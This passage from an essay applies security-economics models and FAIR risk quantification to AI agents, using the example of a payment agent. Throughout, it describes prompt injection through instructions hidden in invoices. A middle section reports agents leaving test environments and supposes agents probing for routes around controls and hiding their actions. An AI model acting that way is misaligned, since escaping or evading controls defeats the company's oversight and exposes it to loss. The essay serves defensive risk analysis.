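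Choi also did not fit the rest of the model to data on AI agents. The values of λ come from IBM's breach costs, with the world average set to 1, which puts retail at 0.71 and healthcare at 2. Better AI can reduce deployment only where λ is above 1, so the choice of scale largely determines which industries appear to be affected. The λ of 4 in the table is twice the healthcare value and was chosen only to give round numbers. The model also uses a single average loss, proportional to deployment and authority, so the risk of a rare disaster affects the budget only by raising that average.

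### Narrowing authority instead of spending more

Suppose the company upgrades from capability 1 to capability 4 but leaves the agent's authority at 1. The best deployment is 4 + 5 + 1 − 2√4 = 6, and the best defense is also 6. The company spends as much on defense as it would with broad authority, but it uses AI three times as widely and earns 18 instead of 2. Reducing λ from 4 to 1 through better separation of data and systems gives the same result. Better AI never reduces deployment when λ is 1 or less, or when authority stays the same as capability grows.

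These figures are a best case, because they assume that the more capable agent is just as productive with narrow authority. Where it isn't, the company can calculate how much lost productivity is worth accepting. If the owner of the payment agent caps its possible losses at $5 million a year, the expected loss before any extra protection drops from $4 million to $1 million. Even the first dollar of extra protection then saves no more than a dollar, so the best budget falls from $1 million to zero. Spending and expected loss together drop from $3 million to $1 million, so the cap is worth having if it costs less than $2 million a year in delayed payments and extra work. The cap has to apply to the year's total, because a thief could split one large payment into many small ones.

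*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes finer limits that reduce usefulness less, such as read-only access to particular database rows, permissions that tighten as the stakes rise, and automatic revocation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's capability from the authority that current evidence justifies. Authority may need to shrink even if the agent hasn't changed, for example because a security control has failed or the agent now works in conditions where it hasn't been tested. In Choi's terms, this separation is a way to stop *a* from rising automatically with θ.

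Another way to narrow authority is to require approval for some actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for how many. If reviewing an action costs *r*, an unreviewed action does expected harm *h*, and a share *u* of actions goes unreviewed, the cost per action is

r(1 − u) + hu(1 + βu)

where β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The best share is (*r* − *h*)/(2β*h*), as long as this lies between zero and one. If a review costs $2, the expected harm is $1 and β is 1.5, the company should leave a third of the actions unreviewed and check the rest. If errors did not spread, it would check none, since each review would cost more than the harm it prevents.

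The formula is a conceptual sketch without estimates, and it assumes every review is perfect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that people who must approve large numbers of actions they did not initiate may tire and start approving them without checking. It adds that having a second AI agent do the review is less secure than using two separate people. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) therefore separates the decision about how much work an agent may handle from the decision about how to allocate scarce review time, which should go where it improves results most. For the payment agent, this probably means reviewing payments that involve new suppliers or changed bank details, even when the sums are small.

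### Attackers who respond to the defense

In the Gordon-Loeb model, the chance of an attempt is the same however well the company protects itself. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add an attacker who weighs costs against gains. The company spends first. The attacker sees the remaining vulnerability *s* and decides how many attempts, *y*, to make. Each attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds independently with probability *s*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

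1 − (1 − s)^y

If success is worth *G*, the attacker stays away when *s* is at most 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), because even the first attempt then costs more than its expected gain. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the "price of deterrence."

Suppose a thief would gain the whole $20 million the payment company would lose, and that the company's protection follows the same curve as before. If each attempt costs the thief $2 million and the company buys no extra protection, the thief will find about three attempts worthwhile, which raises the chance of a loss from 40 to 80 percent. The company's best budget depends heavily on the cost of an attempt.

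| Cost of one attempt | Chance of a loss with no extra spending | Price of deterrence | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 80% | $3.2m | $3.2m |
| $1 million | 90% | $7.2m | $7.2m |
| $400,000 | 96% | $19.2m | $19.2m |
| $300,000 | 97% | $25.9m | $0 |

If the company expected exactly one attempt, the Gordon-Loeb budget would be $1.83 million. Against a thief who can keep trying, the best budget rises to more than ten times that amount and then drops abruptly to zero. Partial protection does little when attempts are cheap, because the thief makes up for lower odds of success by trying more often. The company should therefore either pay for full deterrence or spend nothing.

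Ebel and Mitra sort the company's best decisions into three types, "all in," "some" and "none," and find that small changes in the initial vulnerability can change which type is best. Over broad ranges of vulnerability, the best budget is higher than the Gordon-Loeb one and can approach the entire potential loss. They assume a fixed loss and a risk-neutral company, and their numbers (a $100,000 loss and $3,500 per attempt in one example) are illustrative.

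Hiding instructions in an invoice costs far less than $300,000, so the payment company is probably in the bottom row of the table or below it. The expected loss in that row is $19.4 million, and no affordable improvement in filtering would reduce it by more than the improvement costs. Narrowing the agent's authority would help a great deal. If a limit capped both the company's loss and the thief's gain at $2 million, with attempts still costing $300,000, the expected loss would fall to $1.4 million. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) likewise notes that an agent with more authority is a more valuable target. It also points out that an attacker may succeed without taking over the agent, by using misleading inputs or a request that looks so urgent that a person approves it without checking.

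Attackers can also improve their methods. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which both sides invest in AI and the attacker's AI wears down the defender's. In the model, more defense increases the attacker's return on AI because there is more to wear down. A company that measures its vulnerability with today's attacks may therefore overestimate how well the same protection will work next year.

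### Deterrence, partial protection and faster repair

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, reach less abrupt conclusions. (A Stackelberg model is one in which one side commits first and the other responds, as in Ebel and Mitra's.) They describe a race in which the company looks for a weakness in order to fix it while an attacker looks for the same weakness in order to use it. The company can pay to find weaknesses faster, through automated testing and human testers, or to repair the system faster after a successful attack. The attacker gives up when

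discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (gain per unit of time × search productivity)/cost of searching

If the speed of repair is fixed, the company's best choice depends on the price of discovery. When discovery is expensive, the company buys no extra protection and accepts the risk. At moderate prices, it buys some protection but attacks continue. When discovery is cheap, it buys just enough to make the attacker give up. The budget changes gradually between these cases, without the jumps of the other model. If the company can also pay for faster repair, it may fund discovery, repair, both or neither.

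In one numerical example, the company funds both discovery and repair, and the attacker keeps trying. The chance of a compromise falls from a half to a third, and the expected time the system spends compromised falls from 0.5 to 0.2 units. In another example, with cheaper attacks, the chance of a compromise is 58 percent whether the company can buy only discovery or faster repair as well. Being able to buy faster repair still cuts the expected compromised time by more than half, a benefit the company would miss if it counted only breaches.

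The two models differ mainly in what happens after a failed attempt. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker can try the same weakness again, while in Majumdar and Chavan's race, the company may find and close it first. The race suits software bugs. Ebel and Mitra's model is closer to the case of an agent that remains somewhat susceptible to hidden instructions whatever its owner does, so that owner should take the all-or-nothing result seriously.

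Majumdar and Chavan also assume that losses build up for as long as the system is compromised. This is reasonable for an agent that leaks records or runs up a computing bill, but a $20 million transfer is complete before anyone can repair the system. Their parameters are illustrative too. They compared their formulas with 300 randomly chosen numerical cases, which confirms the mathematics but does not show how well the model describes real attackers.

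### An agent that looks for ways around its limits

In the 2026 incidents at leading developers, some AI agents left their test environments without any outside attacker. Like the attackers in these models, such an agent may try other routes if a control blocks its path to completing a task, and it needs only one that works.

Majumdar and Chavan's results on testing indicate how hard it is to close every route first. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a 5 percent chance of finding any given one that remains, and every repair lasts. Their bound then guarantees that 231 rounds will close them all with 99 percent probability. But if longer interactions keep creating new possibilities, each attack may eventually be closed while there is always another open that a persistent agent or thief could find.

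The comparison is much weaker for deterrence. A thief stays away when the expected gain is less than the cost. An agent loses nothing by trying, and nobody has shown that it weighs attempts against gains this way. If the cost of an attempt is zero in Ebel and Mitra's model, the chance of an eventual breach approaches 100 percent for any vulnerability above zero, and no finite budget on the payment agent's curve can deter further attempts. Ebel and Mitra suggest a worst-case analysis for attackers who may not be rational, which seems a better starting point for agents too. For the payment company, that means calculating how much the agent could transfer if it used every permission it has.

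The company can also control its own agent in ways it can't control a thief. It can record everything the agent does, stop it after the first suspicious attempt, change its instructions or replace the model. It can also give the agent a permitted way to finish the task, which may remove its reason to look for a forbidden one. How well these measures work depends on whether the agent conceals what it is doing, and none of the security economics models here includes concealment.

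Repeated attempts by agents are also less independent than the formula assumes. If three attempts are independent and each has a 40 percent chance of success, at least one will succeed 78 percent of the time. If three copies of the same model try the same thing, the chance that at least one succeeds may stay close to 40 percent, but when the attempt works, it works for all three.

### Incidents that come in clusters

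Attacks on ordinary computer systems also arrive in bursts, for example after someone publishes a weakness. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models a company that adjusts its spending continuously as attacks arrive. It uses a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In the paper's standard case, attacks start at a rate of 27 a year, each one adds 9 to that yearly rate, and half of the increase fades in about 17 days. Each attack directly sets off 0.6 more on average, so the company can expect about 61 attacks in the first year.

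The best plan is to spend more during a burst of attacks and less in quiet periods. Its net benefit is up to 15 percent higher than that of the best constant spending rate, with the largest gains for companies that start with little protection. Very little of this gain comes from reacting to bursts. For a company starting with no protection, a plan that ignores clustering but uses the correct average number of attacks falls only 0.04 to 0.6 percent short of the best plan. That plan also varies spending over the year, but on a fixed schedule, so most of the 15 percent must come from spending more at the start. If a company counted only the 27 attacks expected at the quiet rate, the best plan would beat its plan by 7.6 to 11.4 percent. A good estimate of the average number of attacks therefore matters much more for the size of the budget than knowing how attacks cluster.

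These gains are small partly because of the assumption that the company is risk-neutral. With no extra spending, the company in the standard case expects to lose about $395,000 a year. Its yearly losses vary with a standard deviation of about $119,000, compared with about $66,000 if the same number of attacks arrived independently. Clustering therefore makes bad years considerably worse without changing the average loss, and a risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average, has no reason to pay to reduce this variation.

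Callegaro and colleagues state that only the average loss per breach, $10,000 in their example, affects the best plan. They assume that losses are no larger during a burst than at other times, and acknowledge that this may be unrealistic. They did not fit their parameters to one company's incidents, although their number of attacks is in line with a survey by the insurer Hiscox. Their assumption that attacks cluster has better support, since they cite earlier research in which Hawkes models described recorded data breaches more realistically than models with independent arrivals.

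AI agents could fail together more completely than this. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study groups of agents built on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that can support many different agents. A single fault can affect all of them, so adding more agents does not spread the risk. They distinguish accidents, such as a faulty update, from deliberate attacks, in which an attacker can choose which weakness to exploit and when. Their numbers are illustrative as well.

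Suppose the payment company runs 100 agents, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, and losing all 100 is practically impossible. If every failure comes from a shared flaw, there is a 1 percent chance of losing all 100 at once. Both cases average one failure a year. As long as the losses simply add up, the expected loss is also the same, and a risk-neutral company would spend the same amount on a control that cuts every agent's risk in the same proportion. Raising spending after the first incident, as the clustered-attack model recommends, would come too late if all 100 agents made their bad payments within the same hour.

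## Estimating loss exposure with the FAIR method

The budgets so far used a single loss figure of $20 million for a successful fraud. In practice, one fraud might cost the payment company $5 million and another $40 million. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) turns uncertain estimates like these into a distribution of yearly losses. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes an open version of the method, the *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, which has five stages. The analyst defines a scenario, estimates how often it will cause a loss, estimates how large the loss will be, calculates the risk, and models the effect of new controls.

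### Defining the scenario

A scenario states who bears the loss, which asset is at risk, who or what might damage it, and what event the owner would notice. For the payment company, one scenario could be that a thief hides instructions in an invoice and the agent sends money to the thief's account. The standard also covers errors and failures, so the agent's own mistakes can be included. They need a separate scenario because a mistaken payment to a real supplier happens at a different rate and is easier to recover.

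The Open Group advises analysts to focus on probable scenarios and avoid "speculative, highly improbable ones." This keeps the work manageable and probably leaves out little of the expected loss from ordinary fraud. For AI agents, it could exclude the scenarios that matter most. A disaster that would cost $5 billion and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $5 million a year, which is more than the expected loss from the fraud.

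### Estimating frequency and magnitude

The loss event frequency is the number of attempts per year times the vulnerability. For the payment company, 0.5 attempts a year times 40 percent vulnerability gives 0.2 frauds a year. A company with good records of past frauds can estimate the frequency directly, and the standard recommends working at the highest level that the data support.

An analyst who needs more detail can split both factors again. The number of attempts depends on how often thieves encounter the agent and how likely they are to act when they do. Vulnerability is the probability that a thief's capability exceeds the strength of the protection, with both expressed as percentiles of all attackers. It is hard to see how anyone could place an AI agent on that scale today. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that even in ordinary security,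 frequency is often difficult to model because good data on specific scenarios are scarce.

The loss magnitude is the total cost of one fraud to the company. The standard lists six forms of loss: productivity, response, replacement, fines and judgments, competitive advantage, and reputation. Some losses follow directly from the fraud, and others arise only if customers, regulators or the press react. Harm to a supplier counts only if it costs the company money. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) criticizes FAIR for focusing only on financial losses.

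Experts then give a range for each factor. Suppose the payment company's experts think a fraud would cost at least $4 million, most likely $7 million and at most $44 million. Analysts often convert three such numbers into a PERT distribution, a smooth curve that peaks at the most likely value and has the mean

mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum)/6

Here the mean is (4 + 28 + 44)/6, or about $12.7 million. At 0.2 frauds a year, the expected annual loss is about $2.5 million. An analyst who used only the most likely cost would get a lower figure, $1.4 million, because the calculation would leave out the long range of higher costs.

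### Simulating the years

FAIR uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values from the estimated distributions thousands of times. For each simulated year, the computer draws the number of frauds from a distribution with an average of 0.2 and the cost of each fraud from the PERT distribution, then adds up the costs. If the frauds arrive independently, about 8,190 of 10,000 simulated years have no fraud, 1,640 have one, and 175 have two or more.

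The program then ranks the years by loss. As Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve* explains, the largest loss in 10,000 years marks the 0.01 percent point, the second largest marks the 0.02 percent point, and so on. Together, these points form the loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability that a year's losses exceed each amount. For the payment agent, the 350th-largest loss is about $20 million, so the company has a 3.5 percent chance each year of losing more than that. The 100th-largest loss, about $28 million, is the 1 percent value at risk, which some companies use as a target.

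*Announcing Loss Exceedance Charts in the FAIR-U Training App* (Smith, 2018) shows how a manager might use a loss exceedance curve. In its example, a company has insurance for incidents up to $3.5 million, and the curve gives a 52 percent chance that its losses will exceed that amount. The manager then has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and the curve does not show how much to spend on reducing it.

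### Comparing curves with and without a measure

The analyst values a measure by changing the factors it affects and rerunning the simulation. Suppose the payment company can buy a monitor that stops half of all frauds, or set a payment limit that caps each fraud at $6.5 million.

| | No new measure | Monitor | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $2.5m | $1.3m | $1.3m |
| Chance of any loss | 18% | 10% | 18% |
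| Chance of losing over $10m | 11% | 6% | 2% |
| Chance of losing over $20m | 3.5% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| Chance of losing over $30m | 0.7% | 0.2% | close to zero |

Both measures halve the expected loss, so a risk-neutral company would pay the same for either. A company that could not survive a $20 million loss would much prefer the payment limit. One of FAIR's main advantages over the calculations in the previous sections is that it shows this difference, which is not visible in the averages.

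The monitor saves about $1.27 million a year in expected losses, so it is worth buying if it costs $1 million a year. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026), written for the FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, describes several ways to express this result. The simplest is the return on security investment, which is the expected loss avoided minus the cost, divided by the cost. The monitor's return is 27 percent. For projects that last several years, the paper recommends net present value, which gives less weight to later savings.

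This is a different exercise from solving for the best budget. FAIR needs an estimate of the risk at two levels of spending, while the Gordon-Loeb model needs the whole curve between and beyond them. Two points are easier to estimate, and they suit measures that a company has to buy whole. But they show only that the monitor is better than nothing. If the company can buy protection in small amounts, and protection follows the same curve as before, the results look like this:

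| Yearly budget | Expected loss avoided | Net saving | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $230,000 | $130,000 | 130% |
| $590,000 | $940,000 | $350,000 | 59% |
| $1,000,000 | $1,270,000 | $270,000 | 27% |

The best budget is (√2.53 − 1) million dollars, or about $590,000, compared with $1 million when every fraud cost $20 million. The smallest budget gives the highest return, so a company that ranks projects by return will tend to spend too little. Voicu also argues in *Bringing Financial Discipline to Cyber-Risk Decisions* that a firm should look for the best level of spending instead of the highest return.

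In Voicu's example, a bank considers an email filter that costs $700,000 to install and $100,000 a year to run, and a simulation shows that it would reduce expected losses by $4 million a year. Over three years the net saving is $11 million, or about $8.2 million in present value at Voicu's 15 percent discount rate. Voicu concludes that this is the optimal investment because the present value is positive and the cost is below the Gordon-Loeb ceiling. A filter that cost half as much and worked almost as well would also pass both tests, so the bank would have to simulate several options to find the best one.

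As with the payment agent's three routes, applying the ceiling can mean rejecting a good purchase. Here the ceiling is about $930,000, slightly too low for the $1 million monitor, which saves $270,000 more than it costs. Stogner and Voicu acknowledge that security spending comes in discrete amounts and treat the ceiling as a guide. In *From Gut Feel to Gains*, however, Verslegers and Bobbert report that most of the practitioners they asked do not calculate a return on security investment at all.

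### The expert's worst case becomes a limit

GoldSim's *BetaPERT Distribution*, a page in a simulation program's documentation, defines the maximum of a PERT distribution as its 100th percentile, so no simulated fraud against the payment company can cost more than $44 million. A year's losses can exceed that amount only if several frauds happen in the same year, which occurs in fewer than one simulated year in 1,000. Running more simulations doesn't raise the limit on each fraud, because that limit comes from the expert's estimate.

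This conflicts with the Open Group standard, in which experts choose a range so that the true value is above the maximum one time in 20 and below the minimum one time in 20. An expert who gives a maximum of $44 million therefore means that one fraud in 20 would cost more. If the analyst enters $44 million as a PERT maximum, no simulated fraud costs more than that, and only one in 20 costs more than about $25 million. Some programs, including GoldSim, let the analyst enter percentiles instead. If the analyst expects a fat tail, the Open Group also suggests a log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so the same range can produce much larger losses.

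The maximum also affects the budget, because every $6 million added to it raises the mean by $1 million. If the payment company's experts doubled their worst case to $88 million, the mean cost of a fraud would rise to $20 million and the best budget would rise from $590,000 to $1 million. The experts probably know less about the worst case than about the other two numbers, since few people have seen one.

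### The FAIR Institute's method for AI agents

The FAIR Institute and its members, who promote the method, have adapted it to AI in a series of guides that contain worked examples instead of tests against real losses. In *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, Lebo describes five steps: establish the context, identify scenarios, quantify them, choose treatments and decide. The result is an estimate such as a 5 percent chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a chatbot in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* applies the approach to AI from outside suppliers and adds costs such as those of removing a compromised model and integrating a new one.

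The guide for agents, the FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents*, relies on a guideline from Meta called the "Rule of Two." Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

According to the guide, withholding one of the three properties from an agent "mathematically removes entire loss paths" from the analysis. The guide claims that an agent with all three and no human approval or other check has a vulnerability close to 100 percent against targeted attacks that hide instructions in its input.

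The argument is sound for one kind of attack. A thief who uses an invoice to make an agent send money needs the agent to read the invoice, reach the payment system and make the transfer. If the agent can't do one of these, the frequency of that attack in the FAIR analysis is zero. But an agent that reads only trusted documents can still pay the wrong supplier by mistake, and an employee can still misuse it. The guide's own example of a marketing agent with only one of the properties includes a possible $200,000 loss if an employee extracts customer data.

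The payment agent needs all three properties to do its job, so under the guide its payments would need human approval or another reliable check. The guide also suggests splitting the work into two sessions, so that the session that acts never sees the untrusted input. This protects the company only if nothing harmful passes between them. If the first session summarizes an invoice for the second, the summary may include the thief's instructions. In one of the guide's examples, human approval reduces vulnerability to "near zero", which is optimistic if reviewers have to approve hundreds of routine actions a day.

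That example also contains a counting error and unsupported assumptions. An agent checks 500 vendors a day and sends a harmful email after one check in 200. That makes 2.5 harmful emails a day, but the guide counts 2.5 a week. It prices each at $50,000 to $250,000, for a total of $6 million to $12 million a year. At the daily rate, the total would be at least $31 million, even if the agent worked only 250 days a year. The guide then claims a return of nearly 150 times the $80,000 cost of the controls. It gives no evidence that one check in 200 goes wrong or that every harmful email leads to a large claim. FAIR makes such assumptions easy to find, but an analyst still has to check them.

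Wan, in *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*, uses an extension of FAIR that also models how controls weaken and how a company detects and corrects this. That could suit agents, whose behavior may change when their instructions or tasks do. The model requires a rate of deviations, but Wan concedes there is no firm rule for when an agent's decision counts as a deviation, so it is unclear how a company would measure that rate.

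### SaferAI's causal models

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has developed a related method with more detailed scenarios. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that an analyst should first trace the steps from a source of danger to the harm and then estimate the probability and severity of each path. Tests of an AI model's capabilities measure only the source of danger.

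Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into a procedure. They choose representative scenarios, divide each into parameters that experts can estimate, and estimate the risk without AI. They then select indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score. Finally, a simulation combines the answers. For a cyberattack, the expected yearly damage is

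number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For the payment agent, the thief's hidden instructions might get past the invoice filter 80 percent of the time, the agent might obey them 62.5 percent of the time, and the payment might escape the monitor 80 percent of the time. Multiplying these gives the 40 percent vulnerability used throughout. Separating the steps lets the company test each one and see which control would help most. If better training halved the chance that the agent obeys the instructions, for example, the vulnerability would also fall by half.

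SaferAI estimates the parameters with the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and revise their answers, which analysts then combine. For each parameter, the experts give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant danger.

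Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges express the experts' uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes, so the method probably underestimates total risk when losses have fat tails. They recommend modeling fat-tailed risks separately. They also acknowledge that they make no allowance for paths nobody thought of, and that their selection of scenarios favors attacks that have happened before. Both weaknesses matter for AI agents, which may fail in ways that have no precedent.

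The method also treats some related quantities as independent, although more attackers are likely to try when success is easier. Suppose the payment company thinks two situations are equally likely: fraud is easy, with 0.8 attempts a year and a 70 percent success rate, or it is hard, with 0.2 attempts and a 10 percent success rate. The averages are still 0.5 attempts and 40 percent, which multiply to 0.2 frauds a year. The true average is 0.29, because most attempts happen when fraud is easy. The expected annual loss rises from $2.5 million to $3.7 million, and the best budget from $590,000 to about $920,000.

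A more detailed model doesn't always give a better estimate. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but each expert may imagine a different version of the attack, so their combined answers may not match any one version. An expert who estimates the overall result can also allow for attack routes that the detailed model omits.

### How far to trust the estimates

An analyst is well calibrated if about 90 percent of their 90 percent confidence ranges contain the true value. The Open Group regards calibration as a skill that analysts can learn. In one exercise, they choose between winning $1,000 if the true value falls within their range and spinning a wheel that gives them a 90 percent chance of winning $1,000. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90 percent confident and should widen the range. Analysts can also practice on questions with known answers, such as the wingspan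 of an airliner. It is uncertain how much this practice helps with frauds against AI agents, where analysts have few examples and rarely learn the right answer.

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI in one of them, and their confidence varied greatly. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attacks and the damage, than about probabilities, and more about advanced AI than about weaker systems. Damage is therefore among the estimates they disagreed about more, and it has the greatest effect on a budget for rare, large losses.

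Murray and colleagues also used language models as simulated experts. The models' probabilities were similar to the human experts', but their estimates of total risk were lower and had narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are an improvement only if they contain the true value as often as the human experts' ranges do. The simulated experts gave consistent answers when the researchers switched between two similar benchmarks, but this does not show that the answers were accurate.

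In another check, the researchers secretly changed three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending all 12 to an expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch a planted error, but the test involved only one expert and three changed numbers, and it is little evidence that the other nine were right. SaferAI has not yet compared its predictions with real losses. In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

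A single company can't determine the frequency from its own records either. Three years without a fraud would be only weak evidence that the payment company's estimate of 0.2 a year was too high. The chance of three such years is 74 percent if the true frequency is 0.1, 55 percent if it is 0.2, and 30 percent if it is 0.4. Yet the best budgets for those frequencies are about $130,000, $590,000 and $1.25 million, respectively. Companies could learn much faster by pooling their records, if their agents and controls were similar enough.

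### Ranges compared with colour-coded scores

Defenders of FAIR reply that the usual alternative is worse. Many companies score each risk's likelihood and impact, then plot it on a heat map, a grid coloured green, yellow and red. ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom* reports that the security team at Swisscom, a Swiss telecommunications company, found these ratings biased and ambiguous because people disagreed about what "red" or "high" meant. Multiplying likelihood by impact also produces a number without a clear meaning, because a risk with an impact of 5 is not necessarily five times as bad as one with an impact of 1.

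Scores also hide improvements. On the example scale in The Open Group's standard, an expected annual loss between $1 million and $10 million is "high." The monitor reduces the payment agent's expected annual loss from $2.5 million to $1.3 million, but both amounts are "high," so a manager who saw only the label would conclude that the monitor had no effect.

The reply is a persuasive argument for choosing FAIR over a colour-coded risk matrix. If two experts disagree about a range, they can find out whether they differ on the number of attempts, the success rate or the cost. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't happen, someone can correct it. Neither is possible with a red square on a matrix. But a range that is easier to correct isn't necessarily accurate today, and a budget based on a precise-looking guess may get less scrutiny than one based on a colour.

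The Open Group recognizes that its numbers can also be misleading, so it adds two warning labels. A risk is "fragile" if attempts are frequent and losses are rare only because a single preventive control works. The risk from a payment agent that receives many fraudulent invoices and relies on one filter would be labeled fragile, even if the expected loss were low. A risk is "unstable" if losses are rare only because attempts are rare, with no preventive control in place. This label would apply to an agent with broad access, no such filter and hardly any attempts against it.

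## Heavy-tailed losses and why averages become unreliable

In the simulations of the payment agent, an expert set the maximum loss from a single fraud at $44 million. Losses from an agent that can also reach a credit line, customer records or other companies' systems may have no known maximum. Losses are heavy-tailed when extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. The expected loss, and any budget calculated from it, then depends largely on events that few companies have experienced.

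### The Pareto distribution

The Pareto distribution is the simplest model of a heavy tail. It has a minimum loss, θ, and a tail index, *a*. The probability that a loss *X* exceeds an amount *x* is

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^a, for x ≥ θ

The tail index is a number for how fast the probability of larger losses falls. If *a* is 2, exceeding an amount ten times as large is 100 times less likely. If *a* is 1, it is only ten times less likely, so a lower index means a heavier tail. The mean is

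mean = aθ/(a − 1)

as long as *a* exceeds 1. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The variance is finite only if *a* exceeds 2.

Suppose a successful fraud against the payment agent costs at least $4 million and follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.25. The mean is 1.25 × 4/0.25, or $20 million, the same as the fixed loss in the original example. Yet half of all frauds cost less than $7 million, and 87 percent cost less than the average. One in 100 costs more than $159 million. Frauds in this worst 1 percent cost $796 million on average and account for about 40 percent of the expected loss. The worst one in 1,000, which cost more than $1 billion each, account for 25 percent. (The general formula for the share of the worst fraction *p* is *p*^(1−1/*a*).)

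Dividing the frauds into ranges, each ten times as high as the one before, shows how much frauds of different sizes contribute to the $20 million average. Frauds between $4 million and $40 million contribute $8.8 million, those between $40 million and $400 million contribute $4.9 million, and the next range contributes $2.8 million. The contributions keep shrinking, so they add up to a finite total. With a tail index of 0.9, the same three ranges contribute $9.3 million, $11.7 million and $14.8 million. Each range adds more than the last, so the total has no limit.

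Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that models with an infinite mean fit many real losses better than the alternatives, even though no company can lose an infinite amount. An analyst can always make the mean finite by adding a maximum loss, but Chen and Wang warn that the results may then vary or mislead. The choice of maximum can affect a budget more than anything in the data.

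### Why past losses understate the average

A company that estimates its average loss from its own records will usually underestimate it. In a record of ten frauds, there is a 90 percent chance that none belongs to the worst 1 percent. The average loss in such records is about $12 million instead of $20 million, which would reduce the best budget from $1 million to $560,000. In most of the remaining cases, the estimate is far too high, because one fraud of average size for the worst 1 percent raises the average of the ten to about $90 million and the budget to more than $3 million.

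Longer records improve the estimated average only slowly. With 100 frauds, there is a 90 percent chance that none comes from the worst 0.1 percent, and the average in records without one is about $15 million. With 1,000 frauds, there is the same chance that none comes from the worst 0.01 percent, and the average in records without one is still only $17 million. At one fraud every five years, the payment company would need 5,000 years to record 1,000 frauds.

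Simulation doesn't solve this problem. An analyst can usually halve the error of an average by running four times as many simulations, but with a tail index of 1.25, halving the error takes about 32 times as many. Chen and Wang point out that below an index of 1, the average grows without limit as the sample grows, so Monte Carlo estimates of the mean don't work. At an index of 0.7, a record ten times as long typically shows an average 2.7 times as high.

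### What happens to the budget

A risk-neutral model still works when losses have a heavy tail, as long as the mean is finite and known. With a tail index of exactly 1.25, the payment company has the same expected loss as before, $4 million a year, and the same best budget of $1 million. If a $159 million fraud would bankrupt the company, it may have good reason to stop being risk-neutral, but that reason concerns the company's goal rather than the heavy tail, and it would apply equally to a fixed loss of that size.

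A more serious problem is that the best budget depends heavily on the tail index, which nobody can measure well. If the minimum loss is $4 million and the tail index is 1.5 instead of 1.25, the average fraud costs $12 million and the best budget is $550,000. If the index is 1.1, the average is $44 million and the best budget is $1.97 million. A company that budgets for 1.5 when the true index is 1.1 loses about $1.3 million a year more, on average, than it would with the best budget. The opposite mistake costs about $700,000 a year.

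At an index of 1 or below, the company also has to decide what the largest possible loss is. The table shows the best budget when the loss from each fraud is capped at that amount.

| Tail index | Maximum $100 million | Maximum $1 billion | Maximum $1 trillion | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $0.44m | $0.52m | $0.55m | $0.55m |
| 1.25 | $0.60m | $0.79m | $0.96m | $1.00m |
| 1.1 | $0.73m | $1.05m | $1.55m | $1.97m |
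| 0.9 | $0.96m | $1.59m | $3.53m | none |
| 0.7 | $1.27m | $2.48m | $9.45m | none |

In the two cells marked "none," every budget leaves an infinite expected loss, and another dollar always appears worth spending. The 37 percent ceiling sets no limit there, because 37 percent of an infinite loss is also infinite. With an index of 0.9, the ceiling is $1.4 million if losses cannot exceed $100 million and $7.6 million if they cannot exceed $1 trillion.

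The first column shows that the tail index matters much less when losses cannot go very high. Suppose the company sets a payment limit that reliably caps every fraud at $20 million. For any index between 0.9 and 1.5, the average fraud then costs between $8 million and $11 million, and the best budget for further protection is between $300,000 and $480,000. The limit reduces losses and also lets the company calculate a reasonable budget without knowing the tail index. However, it does not cap losses from leaked records or lawsuits.

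### When sharing losses stops helping

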